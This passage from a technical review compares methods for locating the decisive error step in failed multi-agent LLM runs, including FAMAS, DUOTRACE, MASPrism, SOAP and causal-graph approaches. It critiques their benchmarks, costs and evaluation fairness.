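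Ties may also explain some of the gap between FAMAS and the other formulas. Twenty-one runs allow only a limited number of distinct coverage counts, so plain Kulczynski2 will often give several triples the same score, especially when every run fails. The extra terms in FAMAS break most of these ties. The paper doesn't report how many tasks never succeeded or how many of the plain formulas' misses were ties, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better evidence rather than from breaking ties.

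The ablation (removing parts of the formula one at a time) suggests that most of the gain comes from the special treatment of repetition. The base formula identifies the labelled action in 39 of the 184 cases and the full formula in 54. Removing only $\beta$ or only $\gamma$ lowers the number to 51, while removing the special treatment of repetition lowers it to 43. The results for different values of $\lambda$ support this. As $\lambda$ rises from 0.65 to 0.95, a second occurrence counts for more, and the number of correct actions rises from 47 to a peak of 54. At $\lambda=1$ it falls to 46, but $\alpha$ is undefined there because there is no logarithm to base 1, so that test must have used a modified formula. These experiments used the same 184 logs as the main results, with no separate set for tuning, so the choice of 0.9 may make FAMAS look slightly better than it is.

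Fewer re-runs do less harm than one might expect. Ge and colleagues drew smaller samples from the 20 re-runs, five times for each size.

| Re-runs | Correct agents (mean) | Correct actions (mean) | Correct actions (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6 | 46.0 | 44–49 |
| 10 | 101.4 | 47.6 | 46–49 |
| 15 | 104.6 | 50.8 | 49–54 |
| 20 | 106 | 54 | – |

Five re-runs already give an action-level accuracy of 25%. The count was still rising at 20, so more re-runs might help further.

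Ge and colleagues also sorted the hand-crafted logs into five groups by length. Accuracy was lowest for logs of up to 11 steps, peaked between 12 and 37 steps, and fell for longer logs. They suggest that short logs contain too little to compare and long ones too much noise. The five groups contain only 58 logs in total, so the pattern is tentative.

### Is the comparison with judges fair?

The table in the original paper appears to contain a misprint. It gives the step-by-step judge without the reference answer an agent-level accuracy of 53.44% on the hand-crafted logs, the same figure as for the judge one row above. The step-by-step judge's overall figure of 28.14% would require a hand-crafted figure of about 32.75%. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) lists 34.3% for the same judge. The apparent misprint doesn't affect the overall comparison.

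A bigger problem is that FAMAS and the judges produce different kinds of output. A judge has to pick one step, whereas FAMAS picks a triple, which may cover several steps, and gets credit if the labelled step is among them. In the dragon run, steps 3 and 21 belong to the same triple, so FAMAS can get credit without distinguishing between them, but a judge that picked step 21 would be wrong.

This could make a large difference in long logs. If a triple covers eight steps of a 50-step log, it contains a randomly placed error 16% of the time, compared with 2% for a single step. $\alpha$ steers FAMAS towards such triples because they occur repeatedly in the failed run. On the hand-crafted logs, FAMAS finds ten more labelled actions than plain Kulczynski2 but no more responsible agents. This could be because the extra terms mostly moved the choice towards an agent's more frequent actions, but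 the result would look the same if they made FAMAS better at identifying which of an agent's actions caused the failure.

The studies may also count steps differently. Ge and colleagues report 3 to 65 steps in the hand-crafted logs, while Ma and colleagues report 5 to 130, almost exactly twice as many. Perhaps FAMAS counts an instruction and the action that follows it as one step, which would also make the step it has to find larger.

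Ge and colleagues do not report either of two fairer tests that would be easy to run. One would score FAMAS on the first step in its top-ranked triple, which in the dragon case is step 3, the correct one. The other would count a judge as correct if it picked any step in the labelled triple.

The FAMAS paper defines the error in a way that suits triples. The decisive action is the one that puts the system into a state from which the run can't succeed, and a retry that leads back to the same state counts as the same error. A developer who wants to improve WebSurfer's queries may not care much whether the answer is step 3 or step 21. But the Who&When labels follow the stricter definition, under which only the earliest step counts.

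FAMAS also uses far more information than the judges. A judge reads one log, while FAMAS processes that log and 20 more from extra runs. Each extra run must be labeled as a success or failure, which on Who&When requires the reference answer, so the right comparison is with the judges that received that answer. FAMAS is not purely statistical either, since an LLM determines the triples that its formula uses.

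### What the re-runs cost

FAMAS takes about 105 minutes per failure on average.

| Stage | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the task 20 times | 21 min | 136 min |
| Turning logs into triples | 6 min | 103 min |
| Clustering | 11 min | 9 min |
| Total | 38 min | 248 min |

Scoring takes less than a minute. Four hours per hand-crafted failure may be acceptable for an automatic overnight job, but not for a developer waiting to fix something.

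Reported figures for token use (tokens are the units of text that LLMs process) vary widely. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* gives 431,620 tokens per hand-crafted failure and 116,660 per algorithm-generated one. Both are exactly 20 times its figures for a judge that reads the log once, so they look like estimates, not measurements. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) reports only 47,000 tokens per case for an adapted FAMAS on coding tasks. The logs in its benchmark average about 290,000 characters, or very roughly 70,000 tokens, so that figure seems to leave out many of the tokens needed to parse them. The paper also puts the price of running a coding agent once at nearly a dollar, so 20 re-runs would cost close to 20 dollars per failure.

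This method also requires repeating the task, which is easy with a benchmark question but harder if the agents have sent emails or changed a live database. Even with the Who&When benchmark, Ge and colleagues had to rebuild the systems from their descriptions. They name Qwen2.5-72B as the model for the whole replay and abstraction stage, so it may have been used for the re-run agents as well. If the original agents used another model, the re-runs would show what a somewhat different system tends to get wrong.

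### Later tests and a revised method

Two later papers, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* and the DUOTRACE paper discussed below, include FAMAS in their Who&When comparisons. Both list the same figures for it that Ge and colleagues published, so neither adds independent evidence.

The test in *TrajAudit* comes closest to a replication, but it used a different benchmark, RootSE. RootSE contains 102 failed runs by single coding agents, each labelled with its earliest decisive error. Wang and colleagues gave their version of FAMAS at least three runs per task, including successful ones where they existed. They then passed its ranking to an LLM (Claude Sonnet 4.5), which chose a single step.

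| Method | Exact step, no reference solution | Exact step, with reference solution | Within three steps, no reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, whole log | 24.5% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| TRAIL, a judge with a list of error types | 30.4% | 38.2% | 50.0% |
| FAMAS, adapted | 30.4% | 25.5% | 52.0% |
| TrajAudit | 52.0% | 49.0% | 65.7% |

Here FAMAS has to identify a step, as the other methods do, and most of its advantage disappears. Without the reference solution, it ties with TRAIL and leads the simple judge by six cases. With the reference solution, it falls slightly behind the simple judge. Its stated reason for the failure also matched the human annotators' less often, in 28.4% of cases compared with 42.4% for the simple judge.

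This is not a clean test of the original method, because it uses three runs instead of 20 and doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the LLM that read it. With only one agent, $\gamma$ also becomes the share of all runs that contain a triple, so it favours routine actions such as opening files. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the triples record an agent's actions but not its reasoning, where many coding errors start. For example, an agent that misunderstands a bug report may still perform ordinary actions.

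Ge and colleagues have since changed the counting themselves. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie et al., 2026) describes SkillMorph, a system that improves the written instructions ("skills") that coding agents load before a task. SkillMorph runs each task three times, uses an Ochiai-style score to look for suspicious actions, and traces them back to the instructions that prompted them.

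Coincidental correctness is probably a bigger problem with agents than with ordinary software, because agents often repair their own errors, and plain counting treats each recovered run as evidence that the faulty action is harmless. SkillMorph's main change is therefore to have an LLM look at the few steps before and after each action in a successful run. If the LLM finds that the action introduced an error, the run counts as evidence against that action. Suppose a faulty action occurs in all ten failed runs of a task and in ten successful runs that recovered. Its plain Ochiai score is 0.71, which rises to 1.0 if the LLM recognizes all ten recoveries.

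By design, the LLM only has to decide whether something went wrong at this point, not what caused the whole run to fail. SkillMorph also adds up the counts across related tasks, so an action that goes wrong in one task but appears regularly in the successful runs of others becomes less suspicious.

On coding tasks that SkillMorph had not seen, the revised instructions raised the share of successful runs from 75.4% to 92.2%. With one run per task instead of three, the share rose to 87.7%. Comparing repeated runs therefore helped, but much of the improvement came without it. The experiment measures whether the agents improved, so it doesn't show how often the suspicious actions were decisive errors.

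### Learning what normal runs look like

DUOTRACE, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues use to shorten logs for a judge, scores a failed run without repeating the task. It uses a model of normal behaviour trained on successful runs of other tasks. An LLM generates runs for tasks from several benchmarks, including SWE-bench (software bugs) and WebArena (websites), and DUOTRACE keeps only the runs that reach the right outcome. Training takes a few hours on a single consumer graphics card.

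It represents a run as a tree in which each step is a child of the step that invoked it. It encodes each step's agent, tool and text, and how the text relates to the original task and to the steps above it in the tree. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, learns to reproduce these features for normal steps and to predict how many tokens a step uses. A step that the network reconstructs badly is unusual compared with the runs the network was trained on.

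An error usually makes later steps look unusual too, so a plain anomaly score would have the familiar weakness for symptoms. DUOTRACE tries to counter this by rewarding a sudden rise. If $Z(v)$ is the anomaly score of step $v$, standardized within the run, and $\pi(v)$ is the step that invoked it, the ranking score is

$$R(v)=Z(v)+w\,\max\bigl(0,\;Z(v)-Z(\pi(v))\bigr),$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the rise. Suppose a normal planning step has $Z=0.2$, the bad query it leads to has 1.5, and the empty search that follows has 1.7. By anomaly alone, the empty search ranks first. With $w=1$, the query scores $1.5+1.3=2.8$ and the empty search only $1.7+0.2=1.9$.

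DUOTRACE keeps the top 20% of steps, adds the step above each one and the steps directly below it, and gives this shortened log to a judge. Across six judges on Who&When, it raised agent-level accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points and step-level accuracy by 7.7. The best combination was DUOTRACE with CORRECT, a system that gives the judge condensed descriptions of known errors. CORRECT's step-level accuracy rose from 41.9% to 50.0% overall, and from 20.7% to 31.0% on the hand-crafted logs. That 31.0% is still well below the 41.4% published for FAMAS, although these judges had to name an exact step. The shorter logs also cut CORRECT's running time on the hand-crafted logs from 81.4 minutes to 33.1.

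The filter seems to work very well on its own. Before DUOTRACE adds the neighbouring steps, the top 20% contains the labelled step in 91.4% of the hand-crafted logs and 98.4% of the algorithm-generated ones. The algorithm-generated logs have at most ten steps, so 20% means one or two. If each logged step is one node in the tree, choosing at random between the two candidates would be right at least 49% of the time. Even with DUOTRACE's help, five of the six judges did worse than that on these logs, and only CORRECT, at 58.7%, did better. Either the trees contain more nodes than the logs have steps, or most of the judges are failing to use information that the filter had already found. Reporting how often the top-ranked step is the labelled one would settle this, but the paper gives only the 20% figure.

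Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DUOTRACE measures deviation from learned patterns, not responsibility, so it may rank a harmless oddity highly and drop an ordinary-looking error before it reaches the judge. The training runs may also contain errors, since a run can reach the right answer despite a bad step. Performance also depends on the kind of task. When they trained the filter on information retrieval, programming and text processing and tested it on mathematics, data analysis and multimodal tasks, it still raised CORRECT's step-level accuracy, but only from 21.7% to 28.3%.

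## Scoring the steps of a single failed run

DUOTRACE trains its own network to tell normal steps from unusual ones. Other methods run an existing language model over the log and compute a score from the model's internal numbers while processing it. The model writes no text, and a formula ranks the steps. These methods don't need re-runs of the failed task or its reference answer.

### What a model computes while reading

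A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden representation for every token, a list of numbers that encodes the token's meaning in context. In Qwen3.5-9B the list has 4,096 entries. Averaging the lists over all the tokens in a step gives one vector for the step, and similar steps tend to have similar vectors.

Attention is how the model draws on earlier text. For each token, the model spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it has read so far and takes more information from those with more weight. The total weight that one step's tokens place on an earlier step is a rough measure of how much the later step depends on the earlier one.

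The model also assigns each token $x_i$ a probability based on the text before it. The negative log-likelihood, $-\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$, is high when that probability is low. Its average over a step's tokens measures how surprising the step is, and perplexity is the exponential of that average.

Developers can get these numbers only from models that they run on their own hardware or that otherwise expose their internals. The agents can still use a closed model, because a separate open model can process their log.

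### Surprise and its limits

The simplest rule is to blame the most surprising step. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-9B and found the labelled step in 3.7% of the algorithm-generated Who&When logs and 8.1% of the hand-crafted ones, compared with 12.1% and 5.1% for random guessing. (Their 12.1% is consistent with uniform guessing, unlike the published baseline of 19.1%.) The rule does much worse than chance on the algorithm-generated logs, which are short. It can miss a badly chosen query that reads naturally and instead pick the error message the query leads to.

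Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MASPrism*, therefore use surprise to find symptoms and attention to look for their source. MASPrism uses only prefill, the phase in which a model reads its input before writing anything. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, first reads a log in which every step has been cut to a short prefix. MASPrism marks the most surprising 20% of steps as symptoms, giving priority to those that contain words such as "error", and selects the five earlier steps that receive the most attention from them. The model then reads the log again with the full text of the symptoms and candidates restored. This second prompt asks which earlier step is most responsible, but the model never writes an answer. For a symptom $m$ and an earlier step $k$, the score is

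$$s_{k\mid m}=\frac{A_{m\to k}}{\bar A_m}\,\bigl(1+\max(0,\,N_m-N_k)\bigr),$$

where $A_{m\to k}$ is the attention from $m$ to $k$, $\bar A_m$ is the average attention from $m$ to all earlier steps, and $N$ is a step's average surprise. If a symptom gives step $k$ twice its average attention and is 0.5 more surprising than $k$, then $k$ scores $2\times1.5=3$. MASPrism adds these scores over all symptoms, with a bonus for steps that rank in the top five for several of them.

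This method finds the labelled step in 36.5% of the algorithm-generated logs and 27.6% of the hand-crafted ones. The attention signal behind it is weak but above chance. The labelled step received more attention from symptoms than a random earlier step did in 64% of comparisons in the hand-crafted logs and 56% in the algorithm-generated logs; chance would give 50%. Results also depend on the model used. On the hand-crafted logs, Qwen3-0.6B found 16 of 58 labelled steps, while three larger models each found between 11 and 13. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the signals as "formal causal estimators".

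### SOAP's base score

SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, measures abnormality using a reference collection of failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the collection mainly shows what ordinary steps look like.

SOAP stacks the vectors of all the reference steps into a matrix $R$, one row per step, and applies singular value decomposition:

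$$R=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the reference vectors extend along them. The first directions tend to capture what nearly all steps share, such as the format of the log, and later ones capture finer patterns. SOAP keeps the first 20 and uses a consecutive group of them, called the band. If the band contains $n$ directions, and the vector of step $t$ extends $p_1,\dots,p_n$ units along them, the step's score is

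$$S_t=\frac{1}{q+\epsilon},\qquad q=\frac{p_1^2+\dots+p_n^2}{n},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the band has two directions. An ordinary step extends 8 units along one and 6 along the other, so $q=(64+36)/2=50$ and its score is 0.02. A step that extends only 3 and 4 units has $q=12.5$ and scores 0.08. The less a step has in common with the recurring patterns in the band, the more suspicious it looks.

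### Passing evidence back

The main weakness of such a score is that the steps after a mistake may look more abnormal than the mistake itself, because each agent builds on the text before it. DUOTRACE also tries to counter this problem, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination. They illustrate it with individual runs but don't report how often the base score picks a step that is too late.

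Their remedy is to let each later step add to the scores of the earlier steps it depends on. In a run of $T$ steps, let $a_{ti}$ be the share of step $t$'s attention that goes to the earlier step $i$, counting only the few predecessors that get the most, and let $W_i$ be the total of these shares over all the steps after $i$. The final score of step $i$ is

$$S_i+\gamma B_i,\qquad\text{where}\quad B_i=\frac{1}{W_i}\sum_{t=i+1}^{T}a_{ti}S_t .$$

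$B_i$ is a weighted average of the scores of the steps that depend on step $i$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of $B_i$ to add to the step's base score. Because $B_i$ is an average, having many successors does not by itself raise an early step's score. A step that no later step depends on, such as the last one, keeps its base score.

In one algorithm-generated run, the agents had to find which command someone clicked in a video in a blog post. An agent wrote code that worked only if a web search returned results. The search returned nothing, so the code crashed. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000. For these logs, each step passes evidence only to its strongest predecessor, and $\gamma=0.6$. The fourth column is calculated from the published scores.

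| Step | What happens | Base score | Receives evidence from | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent restates the task | 12.32 | Steps 1, 3 and 5 | 19.94 |
| 1 | An agent submits the faulty code | 17.44 | Step 2 | 30.42 |
| 2 | The terminal reports the crash | 21.64 | None | 21.64 |
| 3 | An agent asks the group to open the link | 15.76 | Step 4 | 28.63 |
| 4 | The same agent repeats the instructions | 21.45 | None | 21.45 |
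| 5 | The run ends without an answer | 4.87 | None | 4.87 |

The crash report has the highest base score. That report depends most on the faulty code in step 1, so step 1 gains $0.6\times21.64$ and correctly moves into first place. Step 3 is a close second, only because step 4 also looks unusual.

Another example comes from TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. The agents must name the character missing from a short program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 1, an agent misreads the program's structure and proposes a dot, but the correct answer is a backtick. A second agent agrees without checking, and at step 5 the Orchestrator gives the dot as the final answer. Step 5 has the highest base score, 0.88, and step 1 has 0.87. Rescoring raises step 1 to 0.95 and leaves step 5 at 0.88, so the decisive error at step 1 now has the highest score.

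This example is less convincing than it looks, because the attention weights hardly distinguished between the steps before the last, which all gained 0.08 or 0.09. Step 1 already had the second-highest score, and it overtook step 5, which as the last step can never gain anything. Excluding the last step would have given the same answer. The same is true of the example from the hand-crafted logs, a search for postage rates, where the final step, step 73, has the highest base score and the decisive step, step 8, has the second highest.

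### Results

For each test, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used 30% of the logs as the unlabelled reference, 20% to choose SOAP's settings and 50% to measure accuracy. They repeated this with three random splits. The step-level figures below are for Qwen3.5-9B without the reference answer.

| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Most surprising step (perplexity) | 3.7% | 8.1% |
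| Longest step | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Best judge (ErrorProbe) | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| SOAP, base score only | 39.2% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP beats ErrorProbe, a multi-stage judge, on both subsets and takes under a second per log, compared with about six seconds for ErrorProbe. On the hand-crafted logs, nearly all of SOAP's advantage comes from the base score. Rescoring adds 8.5 percentage points on the algorithm-generated logs but only 1.2 on the hand-crafted ones, or one more correct answer out of 87 (29 test logs in each of three splits). On CORRECT-Error, a collection of 2,226 failed runs, rescoring adds 0.4 points. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the reading model, it adds 6.9 points on the algorithm-generated logs and none on the hand-crafted ones.

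Even the large gain depends on how many predecessors each step passes evidence to. Accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs is 47.6% when each step passes evidence only to its strongest predecessor, but 41.8% when it passes evidence to the two strongest. If it passes evidence to all of them, accuracy is 40.2%, the same as when the method ignores attention and counts every later step equally. With the DeepSeek model, using two predecessors instead of one eliminates the gain. Perhaps a single predecessor works well because these logs often contain code followed directly by its output, as in the blog-post example.

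Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested whether a simple preference for early steps helps on the algorithm-generated logs, as it should if the base score's main fault is picking steps that are too late. Standardizing the scores within each run and then subtracting a penalty that grows with a step's position gave 40.7%. Choosing the earliest of the five highest-scoring steps gave only 21.2%, which is unsurprising because these logs have at most ten steps. Attention therefore adds information that position does not, at least on this subset. On CORRECT-Error, the position penalty reached 61.6%, almost the same as SOAP's 61.8%.

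Stronger judges reduce SOAP's lead. With GPT-5, ErrorProbe reaches 49.2% on the algorithm-generated logs, slightly ahead of SOAP. If both receive the reference answer, ErrorProbe rises to 53.4% and SOAP falls to 43.4%. On the hand-crafted logs without the answer, SOAP still leads with 34.5%, compared with 25.3% for CHIEF, the best GPT-5 judge. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so this comparison may understate what current judges can do. On the Magentic-One part of TraceElephant, even with the older GPT-4o, ErrorProbe scores 28.3%, compared with 23.2% for SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B.

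SOAP's lead almost disappears at the agent level. It names the responsible agent in 60.3% of the algorithm-generated logs and 67.8% of the hand-crafted ones, while the best judges using the same model reach 59.8% and 65.5%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent-level and step-level accuracy need not rise and fall together. The two can also differ widely. With Qwen3.5-9B, a judge that repeatedly halves the log names the right agent in 62.1% of the hand-crafted logs but the right step in only 13.8%.

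### The labels SOAP still needs

SOAP's settings depend on step-level labels, although the paper's title describes attribution "without step-level labels" and the reference runs have none. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose the layer and the band by checking which combination found the most labelled steps in the validation logs, about 25 from the algorithm-generated subset and 12 from the hand-crafted one. Each layer has 210 possible bands. They then chose among 168 combinations of attention layers, $\gamma$ and number of predecessors. With 12 logs, accuracy can take only 13 values, so luck probably plays some part in which combination scores best. Most of the competing methods were not tuned on the validation logs and ran with the settings their own papers recommend.

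As a control, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced the directions learned from failed runs with random ones, which contain no information about agents, and then retuned the other settings. SOAP still found 33.3% of the labelled steps in the algorithm-generated logs and 25.3% in the hand-crafted ones. It beat the best Qwen judge on the hand-crafted logs. Without retuning or rescoring, random directions found only 13.2% and 9.2%. The reference runs add 14 and 9 points over the tuned random directions, but the labels seem to account for a good deal of the remaining accuracy.

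A logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on the same validation labels found 43.9% of the labelled steps in the algorithm-generated logs, close to SOAP's score, but only 20.7% in the hand-crafted logs. A developer with a dozen labelled runs would apparently do better to tune SOAP than to train a classifier.

It is also unclear what the base score detects in the hand-crafted logs. Choosing the step whose vector has the smallest magnitude is right 26.4% of the time. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues scaled all the vectors to the same magnitude, the base score's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 23.0%, even with a newly chosen band. Magnitude may partly reflect the amount of text in a step, because averaging over many different tokens tends to produce a smaller vector. In the postage example, the two highest-scoring steps both include web page contents. SOAP does far better than picking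 the longest step, so length can't be the whole explanation, but the score may partly reflect a type of step that often contains errors in Magentic-One.

SOAP can use reference runs from another system. With the DeepSeek model and a reference built from hand-crafted logs, it finds 39.7% of the labelled steps in algorithm-generated logs, down from 45.5%. But this test still used labels from the algorithm-generated logs to choose the settings. A developer with a new system would have to label some failures first or accept settings tuned elsewhere, and the test doesn't measure how well settings tuned elsewhere work. MASPrism uses the same settings for both Who&When subsets, so its 36.5% and 27.6% may be a better guide to what a developer can expect without labels.

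### Successful runs and synthetic errors

Successful runs are another possible reference, and they are easy to collect. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, train a method called OAT on about 100 of them. It uses a neural controlled differential equation, a network that learns how a run's vectors normally change from step to step. For each step of a failed run, the network produces the vector $\hat h_t$ it would expect in a successful run, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from the actual vector:

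$$e_t=\lVert h_t-\hat h_t\rVert^2 .$$

OAT looks for every uncorrected mistake that contributed to the failure, not just the decisive one. On failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark that also supplied the training runs, it had an F1 score of 0.435. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are real errors with the share of real errors that are flagged. GPT-5, used as a judge, scored 0.181, which is lower than the 0.255 from picking one step at random, so it was a weak baseline. Isolation forest, a standard outlier detector that looks at each step separately, scored 0.411, so modelling the flow of the run added little on this measure.

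On Who&When, OAT's three highest-scoring steps include the labelled one in 45.1% of logs. Three random picks would include it in roughly 30%, so OAT's scores provide some useful information. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used OAT to pick a single step, it picked the labelled one in 16.7% of the algorithm-generated logs and 10.1% of the hand-crafted ones. Yeh and colleagues find that OAT reliably flags steps where an agent explicitly reports a failure. In one run they describe, it flags both an invented fact at step 7 and the resulting error at step 9. Flagging both fits their definition of an error, but OAT cannot distinguish the original error from the one it caused.

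StepFinder learns from failures with known causes. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, had an LLM write 4,168 failed runs, each with an error at a known step, and trained a small network to find the errors. A separate embedding model turns each step into a vector. The final score has three parts:

$$\ell_t+\beta\,\Delta_t-\lambda\,\frac{t-1}{T-1}.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the network's estimate, $\Delta_t$ measures how abruptly its internal state changes at step $t$, and the last term penalizes later steps in a run of $T$ steps. Zhu and colleagues added the penalty because models that score steps on their content tend to attribute the failure to later ones. Without the penalty, accuracy falls by nearly three points on each subset.

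Zhu and colleagues report step-level accuracies of 29.6% and 23.0% for StepFinder, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues got 15.9% and 13.3% with Qwen3.5-9B. The second test replaced StepFinder's embedding model with Qwen's hidden representations and used different test splits, so it isn't an exact replication. The original figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because Zhu and colleagues chose separate settings for each subset by a grid search over many combinations and describe no separate validation set.

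*ReCast* offers one reason why all these methods struggle to isolate the decisive step. In both text embeddings and a model's last-layer representations, the decisive step is similar to the step before it and to the other steps in the run. *ReCast* therefore trains an encoder on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, using step labels to make the representations of decisive steps more distinct from the rest. The training puts extra weight on separating the decisive step from the one just before it and from the earlier step that the encoder is most likely to mistake for it. In the paper's tests, this improves on the strongest competing method by 5.7 points on the algorithm-generated logs and 9.2 on the hand-crafted ones, but it requires a label for the decisive step in every failed training run.

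## Inferring a causal graph from execution logs

Spectrum analysis and anomaly scores rank steps without modelling how one step affects another. In September 2025, Ma and colleagues proposed a method that models these effects with a causal graph built from the log. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second. The method looks for the agent whose correction would help most, then searches that agent's steps for the critical one. To diagnose a failure, it estimates the effect of each correction from the causal model instead of running the task again.

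### Reversing the data flow

The method starts with a graph of data dependencies. Each node is a step, together with its agent and context, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second uses the first's output. Ma and colleagues then reverse every arrow, following a principle they call performance causal inversion, and the result is supposed to be the causal graph.

Reversing the call arrows makes sense in microservice applications, which consist of many small programs that call one another over a network. On a map of these services, an arrow from A to B means that A calls B. Hardt, Orchard and colleagues (2023) note in *The PetShop Dataset* that such a map is not itself a causal graph. PyWhy's *Finding the Root Cause of Elevated Latencies in a Microservice Architecture*, a tutorial on causal analysis software, gets a causal graph by reversing the arrows. If a shop's website calls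 an order service and waits for the reply, a slow order service makes the website slow, so the causal arrow points from the order service to the website.

In the agents' graph, however, the arrows show which agent passes data to which. Ma and colleagues use the example of an agent A that collects data and an agent B that analyses it. If A supplies bad data, B's analysis fails. The data arrow from A to B already points from cause to effect, so reversing it makes it point from effect to cause. The paper therefore contradicts itself when it describes A's performance as the cause of B's and also describes the reversed arrows as pointing from cause to effect.

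Agents call one another, and here too a delay can pass back from the called agent to its caller. When Magentic-One's Orchestrator waits for WebSurfer, a slow WebSurfer delays the Orchestrator. But WebSurfer's report is also data, so the data graph already has an arrow from that report to the Orchestrator's next step.

The direction of an arrow matters because, as Hardt and colleagues explain, causal methods treat a component as a root cause if the components that feed into it cannot explain its abnormal behaviour. In the supermarket run, the query is abnormal given the user's question, but the empty page is normal given the query, so the query is the root cause. If the arrow between them were reversed, nothing would explain the empty page, and the query would look normal because empty pages often go with overly narrow queries. The method would then wrongly identify the empty page as the root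 cause.

The reversal also conflicts with the paper's equations, in which an agent's performance depends on the quality of the input from its parents in the graph. After reversal, the data collector's parent is the analyst, who acts later. If the collector does nothing else, no arrows leave its node, so correcting it would not affect any other agent in this graph.

The reversed arrows may just be a route for tracing a failure back to its source. AgentTrace, a system described by Qi and colleagues, makes tracing a separate step. It first builds a graph from the order of events, the messages and the data dependencies, then follows the links backwards from the visible error. Ma and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the limits of their principle, but the version they posted has no appendix. Its main text mentions feedback loops and failures of collaboration as difficult cases, but doesn't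 discuss the direction of the arrows in the example.

A data graph also shows little more than the order of the log if every agent reads the whole conversation so far, because every earlier step then has an arrow to every later one.

### Shapley values and the bottleneck score

To measure each agent's importance, Ma and colleagues use Shapley values, a way of dividing the result of teamwork among the members. Let $v(S)$ be the result when only the agents in group $S$ contribute. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the $n$ agents could join:

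$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,:\,i\notin S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose a run by a collector and an analyst has failed, and let $v(S)$ be the chance of success if the agents in $S$ work correctly while the others repeat what they did. Correcting neither agent gives 0, correcting only the collector 0.6, correcting only the analyst 0.1, and correcting both 0.9. Correcting the collector adds 0.6 if it is corrected first and $0.9-0.1=0.8$ if it is corrected second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.7. Correcting the analyst adds 0.1 if it is corrected first and $0.9-0.6=0.3$ if it is corrected second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.9, the whole improvement.

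The paper doesn't specify its $v$, so this choice is only one possibility. It approximates the values by random sampling because the number of groups doubles with each extra agent. For teams the size of those in Who&When, there are few groups anyway (64 for six agents), and the harder part is finding out what each group would have achieved.

The paper combines importance with the benefit of correcting the agent in a bottleneck score:

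$$BS_j=\hat\phi_j\,\bigl(Y_j^{\text{cf}}-Y^{\text{original}}\bigr)\,I .$$

Here $\hat\phi_j$ is the estimated Shapley value, $Y^{\text{original}}$ is the actual outcome, and $Y_j^{\text{cf}}$ is the simulated outcome if agent $j$ performs normally. $I$ is presumably 1 if the simulated outcome passes a threshold for success and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the collector scores $0.7\times0.6=0.42$. The analyst scores zero because correcting only the analyst gives a 10% chance of success, which is below the threshold.

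The bottleneck score doesn't account for when an error occurs, although the decisive error is defined as the earliest one whose correction would make the run succeed. In the supermarket run, correcting either the query writer or the answer writer would be enough. With only these two agents and the same $v$, each has a Shapley value of 0.5 and a bottleneck score of 0.5, so the score doesn't single out the query writer, whose error is decisive because it came first.

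### From agents to steps

An algorithm called CDC-MAS then looks for the critical step. It has four stages:

1. Describe each step by its technical complexity, its interaction with other agents, its timing and the consistency of its text. A neural network also summarizes the task, the agents' settings and the course of the run in a context vector, which stands in for confounders such as task difficulty.
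2. Test which steps remain statistically associated after taking the context vector into account, and link them.
3. Give each link a direction, again using the context vector to separate causal links from spurious ones.
4. Rank the steps by their estimated average causal effect on failure. The effect along one path is the product of the effects of its links, which come from linear regressions. The algorithm adds up all the paths from a step and adjusts for context.

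The final ranking also takes into account the expected benefit of correcting the step and the stability of the estimate when the data are resampled. The benefit of correcting step $k$ is

$$\Delta_k=E[Y\mid do(X_k=x_k^{\text{optimal}})]-E[Y\mid X_k=x_k^{\text{observed}}],$$

where $do$ means setting the step to that value by intervention instead of merely observing it.

Stage 4 can rank symptoms above causes for much the same reason as correlation. Suppose a query affects a search result, the result affects an answer, and the answer affects the outcome, with an effect of 0.8 at each link. If the context adjustment is the same for all three, the query's effect on the outcome is $0.8^3\approx0.51$, the search result's is 0.64 and the answer's is 0.80. The answer ranks first, even though all the arrows point the right way. The other terms in the final ranking might correct this, but the paper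 doesn't give their weights.

It is also unclear how the method estimates effects on failure from Who&When, which has no successful runs for comparison. Ma and colleagues don't mention adding any. They use 80% of the benchmark for training, so perhaps the method learns partly from the labelled steps. That would make it more like an ordinary classifier than they describe.

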